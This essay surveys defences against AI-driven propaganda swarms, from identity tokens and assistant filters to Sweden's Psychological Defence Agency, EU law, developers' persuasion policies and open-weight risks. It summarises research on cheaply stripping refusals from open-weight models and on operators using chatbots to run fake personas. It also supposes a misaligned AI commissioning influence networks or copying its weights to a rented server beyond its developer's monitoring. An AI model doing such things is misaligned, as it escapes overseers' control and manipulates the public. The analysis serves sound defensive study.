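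Schroeder and colleagues, who wrote about AI swarms, count stronger proof of identity among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but they list several problems with it. Millions of people online have no identity papers. Dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity to speak safely, and thieves can take over verified accounts. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and rechecking them from time to time.

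Whoever issues the tokens also gains power. Myanmar has long denied citizenship to most Rohingya, so a system based on its identity papers would have silenced many of them. The army could also have obtained tokens for as many invented people as it liked. Having several independent issuers would make such abuse harder, but a person who could get a token from each could again open several accounts.

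Even a perfect token proves only that a person owns the account. The hundreds of people in the Myanmar military's secret Facebook operation could each have verified an account. An owner can also let an AI write every post, or rent the account to a stranger. If owners accepted $50 each, a campaign could rent 1,000 verified accounts for $50,000, and readers might trust them more than they trust unverified accounts today. Personhood checks are therefore much better for limiting the number of accounts than for deciding which ones to believe.

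### AI assistants as filters

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects people's own AI assistants to protect them from manipulation by other AIs. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to summarise arguments from a popular podcast, including his. In their summary, a persuasive AI will encounter the user's assistant, which will be at least as smart and will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. LeCun also argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures.

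Part of this is already plausible. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories and corrected most of the foreign falsehoods in NPR's test. An assistant can also check every claim in a long conversation, which hardly anyone would do.

However, an assistant as smart as the attacker can still be fooled if the attacker controls the evidence. On the morning after the Talarico videos appeared, a smarter model than Gemini would have found the same pages. An assistant might also become more hostile, as the agents in the radicalisation experiment did. In either case, it may pass the manipulation on to its owner, who may trust the message more because it came from the assistant.

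Spam is also easier to define because almost nobody wants it, while people do want to hear from campaigners, preachers and friends with strong opinions. An assistant that blocked everything persuasive would leave its owner badly informed, and blocking only what the owner already disliked would make divisions worse.

If many people use the same assistant, one mistake can mislead all of them at once. Suppose a typical false message fools 10 per cent of its readers, or a million people out of 10 million. If all 10 million used an assistant that missed only one false message in a hundred, the average number of people fooled per message would fall to 100,000, but the message it missed would fool all 10 million. An attacker with a copy of the assistant could test messages in private until one worked.

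Schroeder and colleagues propose a more modest tool, an optional "AI shield" that marks posts likely to come from a swarm and lets the user hide them. Shields could also share anonymous reports to give an early warning. In Myanmar, such a network might have detected the matching warnings within hours, but only if users had given it access to their private messages. A swarm could also mislead the network by falsely reporting its opponents and approving its own posts.

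LeCun's argument from history assumes that defenders can try again after a failure. In the same collection of arguments, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a failure of cybersecurity but not from an existential catastrophe. His objection is weak for ordinary propaganda, since a society can survive a bad rumour and improve its filters afterwards, but much stronger for a forgery that starts a war before anyone has updated the filters.

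A user's AI assistant might itself be the hostile AI. It would know what the user fears, choose what they read, and not need fake accounts. The user could reduce this danger by keeping some sources the assistant doesn't select, such as a newspaper, the radio or a neighbour from the opposing side.

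## Government agencies, laws and developers' limits

Someone who reads several newspapers can catch many falsehoods, but can't find out who hacked a text-message company or who paid for a thousand accounts on X. Governments can investigate both, and they can make rules for platforms and AI developers. Sweden created an agency for such work in 2022. In 2024 and 2025, the United States closed or cut several units that tracked foreign influence.

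### Sweden and the kidnapping rumour

A Swedish law of 1990, known as LVU, lets social services take a child at risk of harm into care even if the parents object. In late 2021 people began posting angrily about an Iraqi immigrant whose children had gone into care. The posts grew into a claim that the Swedish state was kidnapping Muslim children. The New York Times' *Sweden Is Not Staying Neutral in Russia's Information War* (2023) points out that the father was not Muslim but Mandaean, a follower of an ancient religion from southern Iraq.

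In Aaj News' *Sweden battles disinformation on 'kidnappings' of Muslim children*, the terrorism researcher Magnus Ranstorp traces the campaign mainly to a Facebook group where parents described losing their children. Radical imams, a new Swedish party called Nyans and an Egyptian YouTube channel with nearly a million subscribers took up the stories. Social workers received threats. According to the Swedish Defence University's *LVU campaign highlights vulnerabilities in society* (2023), Swedish Muslim organisations that rejected the kidnapping claim drew heavy criticism from abroad.

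The Psychological Defence Agency opened in January 2022, just as the claim was spreading. In *Sveriges psykologiska försvar*, a lecture reviewing the agency's first years, its head, Magnus Hjort (2024), finds that the claim had circulated since at least 2010. It became more dangerous after a far-right politician burned a Quran outside the Turkish embassy in Stockholm in January 2023. Al Qaeda and Islamic State then began to name Sweden as a priority target, and Russia amplified the idea that Sweden hated Islam.

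In February 2023, more than a year after the claim took off, the government told the Psychological Defence Agency to strengthen resistance to the campaign and advise those it affected. The Government of Sweden's *Government taking strong action against disinformation and rumour-spreading campaign* (2023) also describes an extra 4 million kronor for the National Board of Health and Welfare to explain what social services do, and plans for tougher penalties for threatening officials. In August the Psychological Defence Agency received more money and another assignment, according to the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *New assignment and increased funding to Psychological Defence Agency* (2023). The agency trained council staff who handled child welfare cases among immigrants, and publicly named the Egyptian channel, which stayed online.

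The campaign faded, but Hjort, the agency's head, doesn't claim the credit. He thinks the war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, drew away most of the Islamist groups that had been attacking Sweden. The campaign's decline is therefore very weak evidence that the agency works.

Researchers at the Swedish Defence University concluded that the rumour spread because some residents already distrusted the authorities. They want officials to rebuild that trust as well as correct the falsehoods. A leaflet about the law won't do much to reassure a parent who has had a bad experience with a social worker.

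### Text messages calling for revenge

In August 2023, about 15,000 people in Sweden received text messages urging revenge on those who had burned the Quran. The senders had broken into a Swedish company's bulk messaging service. In September 2024, the prosecutor Mats Ljungqvist blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard (ABC News, *Sweden says Iran was behind thousands of text messages calling for revenge*). Iran's embassy called the accusation "baseless" (BBC, *Sweden blames Iran for cyber-attack after Quran burnings*). Swedish officials published little of the evidence behind their conclusion.

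The Swedish Security Service's *Foreign power influence campaign carried out through breach of data security* (2024) lists making Sweden look anti-Islamic and dividing its people among the campaign's aims. The messages could have divided people because a few Muslim readers might act on them, and because other readers might conclude that their Muslim neighbours were planning revenge. The service did not link any violence to the messages. Only about one resident in 700 received one, so more people probably heard about them from the news.

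The investigators thought they knew who was responsible, but they had to close the case because they could neither prosecute the suspects abroad nor extradite them to Sweden.

### A network that took both sides

The Psychological Defence Agency's best-documented success came in 2026, when its *Nätverket Holiday* described a partly AI-run network of about 1,200 accounts on X, which the agency nicknamed Holiday. The accounts made more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares. In spring 2025, some praised a political proposal while others attacked it. They also chatted about football and the coming holidays, probably to seem human.

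The network went quiet in late 2025 and returned a few months later, larger and more autonomous. Its accounts now ran around the clock, joked, used sarcasm and argued with real people about that day's popular topics on Swedish X. Their posts got more views and likes than before, and real users replied to them. The agency calls this a polarising effect, though it measured the tone of posts rather than whether Swedes came to dislike each other.

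Staff at the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, spotted the first accounts after doing an exercise with the agency, and the agency's analysts then found the rest. Together, the agency and the regulator that coordinates the EU's Digital Services Act in Sweden alerted X. The company decided that the accounts broke its own rules on coordinated fake behaviour and closed them all in summer 2026, more than a year after the first phase began.

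The agency says it has evidence that a state ordered the network from a supplier in East Asia, but it hasn't named the state or made a definitive technical attribution. Some of the accounts had previously posted under other names in campaigns aimed at the United States, China and Taiwan, probably for different customers. An account's history may therefore lead investigators to the supplier without revealing who is paying now. The supplier takes orders through the messaging app Telegram, so an AI with money and a Telegram account might be able to place one.

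### Judging the agency

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency had 86 employees at the end of 2025 and cost 172 million kronor that year, roughly 17 kronor per resident. In its *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026), the agency rates its own results as "good", a rating it can give when results are at least as good as the year before. It reached about 18,000 people through training and talks, sent the government 37 written reports and helped other organisations respond to influence campaigns about 20 times. These figures measure the agency's activity but not whether Swedes became harder to manipulate.

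Outside evaluations don't settle the matter either. NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre in Riga, assessed the agency's courses. Linnaeus University's *Public authority and media resilience* is an agency-funded interview study of how journalists and officials handled the LVU campaign. A better test would be to train a randomly chosen group of councils first, then send all the councils the same harmless mock campaign and compare how soon each one noticed it. The Riksbank's discovery is a promising example, but nobody knows whether its staff would have noticed the accounts without the exercise.

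Critics feared from the start that the agency would police opinion. The European Conservative, an opinionated magazine, described it as inoculating Swedish minds against whatever the state deemed untrue. The main safeguard is that the agency may deal only with campaigns from abroad. In 2023 its officials told The New York Times that they did not ask platforms to remove accounts.

The restriction to foreign campaigns is hard to apply, because foreigners often repeat what citizens say. The LVU campaign began with parents in Sweden, and Ranstorp thinks its Swedish and foreign parts can't be separated. The leader of Nyans admitted that the kidnapping claim was false but still called Sweden "an anti-Islamist country", a political opinion he is entitled to hold even if it helps Iran. The Psychological Defence Agency's *Freedom of expression* acknowledges that it can be difficult to tell misleading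 information from someone's opinion.

The agency went further than its 2023 practice when it alerted X to the Holiday network. This seems fairly safe, because the complaint was about fake identities and coordination, not opinions, so real Swedes who agreed with one of the accounts could still say so.

The agency counts something as improper influence only if a foreign actor is behind it and intends to harm or influence Swedes. This definition might not cover a misaligned AI, such as one running without an owner on a server in Stockholm. In practice, analysts would probably assume a foreign state was behind it and start work anyway.

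### The American closures

The State Department's Global Engagement Center had exposed foreign propaganda since 2016, with about 120 staff and an annual budget of about $61 million. It closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew its authority. A smaller successor lasted until April 2025, when Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, shut it down and said the office had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans.

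In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which was created in 2017. She wanted to free staff for more pressing work and cited the risk of "weaponization". In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts to her office, including to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence campaigns. She called the center redundant and accused the previous administration of using it to justify suppressing free speech.

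The complaint about free speech has some basis. Before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms to expect a Russian leak of hacked material. When the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter, Facebook reduced the story's reach and Twitter blocked links to it. The laptop was real, and the FBI had held it since 2019. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Facebook shouldn't have demoted the story. The Global Engagement Center had also given $100,000 to a British organisation that separately rated several conservative American news sites as risky places to advertise. The grant was for work outside the United States, but the sites' owners were understandably angry.

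In 2024, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that those contacts had caused the platforms to restrict their posts. The Court did not decide whether the contacts were legal.

Defenders of the units reply that the work was mostly about foreigners and that nobody else could do it. James Rubin, who had led the Global Engagement Center, called the closure of its successor "unilateral disarmament". Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council said that the Foreign Malign Influence Center existed to reduce duplication between agencies, so calling it redundant made little sense. Defenders can also point to an FBI tip in 2020, during the same election as the laptop story, that led Facebook to a Russian-run fake news site, which had hired unsuspecting American freelancers.

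The 2020 tip concerned who controlled a site, which the FBI could check, while that year's warning about leaks led platforms to suspect a true story because of when it appeared. Officials could have kept sending tips about fake accounts and stopped giving broad warnings that left platforms to guess, but closing the units ended both.

Before the 2024 election, federal agencies publicly blamed Russia for a fake video of destroyed ballots in Pennsylvania about a day after it spread. In October 2026, the company Graphika and other independent researchers linked the fake Talarico video to Storm-1516, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article by Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024, which helped researchers recognise the method.

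Private researchers can therefore identify a familiar group quickly, but they can't recruit a source inside it or intercept its messages. The KGB's Klan letters show how much those methods can matter. Gabbard's office said it would move the center's essential work elsewhere, so some of it may continue out of public view. Nobody yet knows whether the closures affected the midterms. Staff at Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency list the closures, along with American plans to leave a European centre on hybrid threats, among the reasons Sweden's position has become harder to predict.

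### What European law can reach

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

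The Holiday accounts clearly deceived people. But a regulator would also have to show that the accounts led, or were meant to lead, someone to make a harmful decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and a thousand sarcastic comments about the budget might not meet that test. The law is better suited to a chatbot that talks one person into giving away their savings. It also matters for misaligned AI, because a company can break the rule without intending any harm and so can't excuse itself by saying that its system learned to manipulate people by accident. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so some of the most likely propagandists are exempt.

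Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it was made with AI. The same goes for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Developers must also put a machine-readable mark in what their systems produce. An amending law gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the mark.

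The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their services might harm elections, public debate or public security, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover if they don't comply. The Act doesn't require them to remove every lawful falsehood, and it does little about private messages, such as the chain letters in Myanmar.

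| EU rule | Against a foreign operator | Against an AI with no accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Can apply if the AI's output is used in the EU, but regulators can seldom collect a fine abroad | Nobody to fine, except perhaps a company that supplied the system |
| Disclosure duties | A dishonest operator ignores them, but a careless one may leave a developer's mark in an image | The AI could use a model that adds no marks |
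| Duty to assess systemic risks | The platform must address fake accounts wherever the operator is | The platform can remove the accounts without knowing who runs them |

The Digital Services Act looks the most useful of the three, because it applies to platforms, which can be located and fined and have a business to protect. Enforcement has been slow, however. The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. A year later it issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Researchers need that access to find networks like Holiday, but the fine wasn't for failing to stop one.

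### Developers' rules on persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a danger that could delay a model's release. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. The company would not release a model that still scored "high" on any of these after safeguards. In 2024 GPT-4o scored "medium" for persuasion.

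In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks tracked under its safety framework. It said it would handle the risk through its terms of use, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, its rules for how models behave, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its criteria include whether a danger is measurable and whether it is sudden or irreversible. Propaganda usually works slowly and alongside many other causes, so there is a reasonable case for treating it differently. But terms of use take effect mostly after a model is available, whereas tracking persuasion as a risk could have led OpenAI to withhold a model from the public.

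Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. That November, Google reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached the threshold. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published experiments with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model they tested could manipulate people when told to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. The amount of manipulative language it used did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

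Those experiments suggest that developers can measure at least part of the risk. But the Holiday network was worrying because its 1,200 accounts appeared to be separate people, and a test of one model talking to one person would not capture that. A model could run all 1,200 accounts while staying below Google's threshold.

OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess. OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation in Europe, even though it stopped tracking that risk under its own framework in April 2025.

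### What account bans accomplish

Developers also watch for misuse and sometimes publish what they find. The news site Dagens summarises an OpenAI report on accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin brand with about 1.4 million subscribers on Telegram. The users had ChatGPT write posts in Russian, English and Spanish. They also asked it for help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, one of which involved inflaming protests in Madagascar. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no evidence that anyone had carried out the plans for Africa.

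The operators once generated seven tweets with a single prompt and posted them from six accounts. The tweets' views ranged from 57 to over 150,000, and the accounts' follower counts from 827 to more than 600,000. AI made the tweets easier to write but did not solve the shortage of readers. OpenAI rated the operation near the middle of its six-point scale for how far such campaigns spread.

In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its model Claude to write content, manage over 100 fake personas and decide when each should like, share or comment on a real person's post. None of the operation's posts went viral. Anthropic could see these decisions because they took place on its own service, whereas a social media platform would have seen only the resulting likes and comments.

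Reports like these reveal methods that outsiders could hardly discover, but they cover only the users whom a company caught and chose to write about. A ban may also just send the user elsewhere. Suppose that 70 per cent of campaigns use a developer's online service, that developers catch half of those, and that half of the banned users switch to an open-weight model. The bans then end

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 18 per cent

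of campaigns. That is worth having, and some of the rest will lose time while they move. The figure will fall as open-weight models become easier to use.

### Once the weights are public

The developer of a commercial chatbot trains it to refuse certain requests, runs filters that check what goes in and comes out, and watches accounts for suspicious patterns. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, gets neither.

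A downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but they are stored as numbers in the file, which the user can change. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a large Llama 2 model with further training that cost less than $200. The next year Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When they suppressed it, the models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other ability. An altered model can therefore write about as well as the original. The groups behind most of the agent campaigns reported in September 2026 had reportedly switched off the safeguards in open-weight models.

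Researchers have had some success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons, and the model still lacked that knowledge after a good deal of further training. The method suits virology because relatively few documents contain the dangerous details. It would hardly work for persuasion, because a model can learn that from novels, advertisements, sermons and family arguments, and a model trained without any of those would be useless for much else.

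The law can't fully prevent the misuse of open-source models. The AI Act's bans and disclosure duties apply to open-source systems too, and a regulator can fine the company that released one. But the company can't recall the copies, and an operator who has removed the model's refusals won't keep the disclosure marks just because Article 50 requires them. The developer's last real chance to limit misuse is before it publishes the weights. Holding back only the strongest models might not help much, because in the persuasion experiments the right training could make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one.

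If a misaligned AI copied its own weights to a rented server, the copy would run without its developer's filters and monitoring. It would keep running even if the developer closed every account the developer knew about. The company that rented out the server could still switch off that copy if it knew the customer was a misaligned AI.
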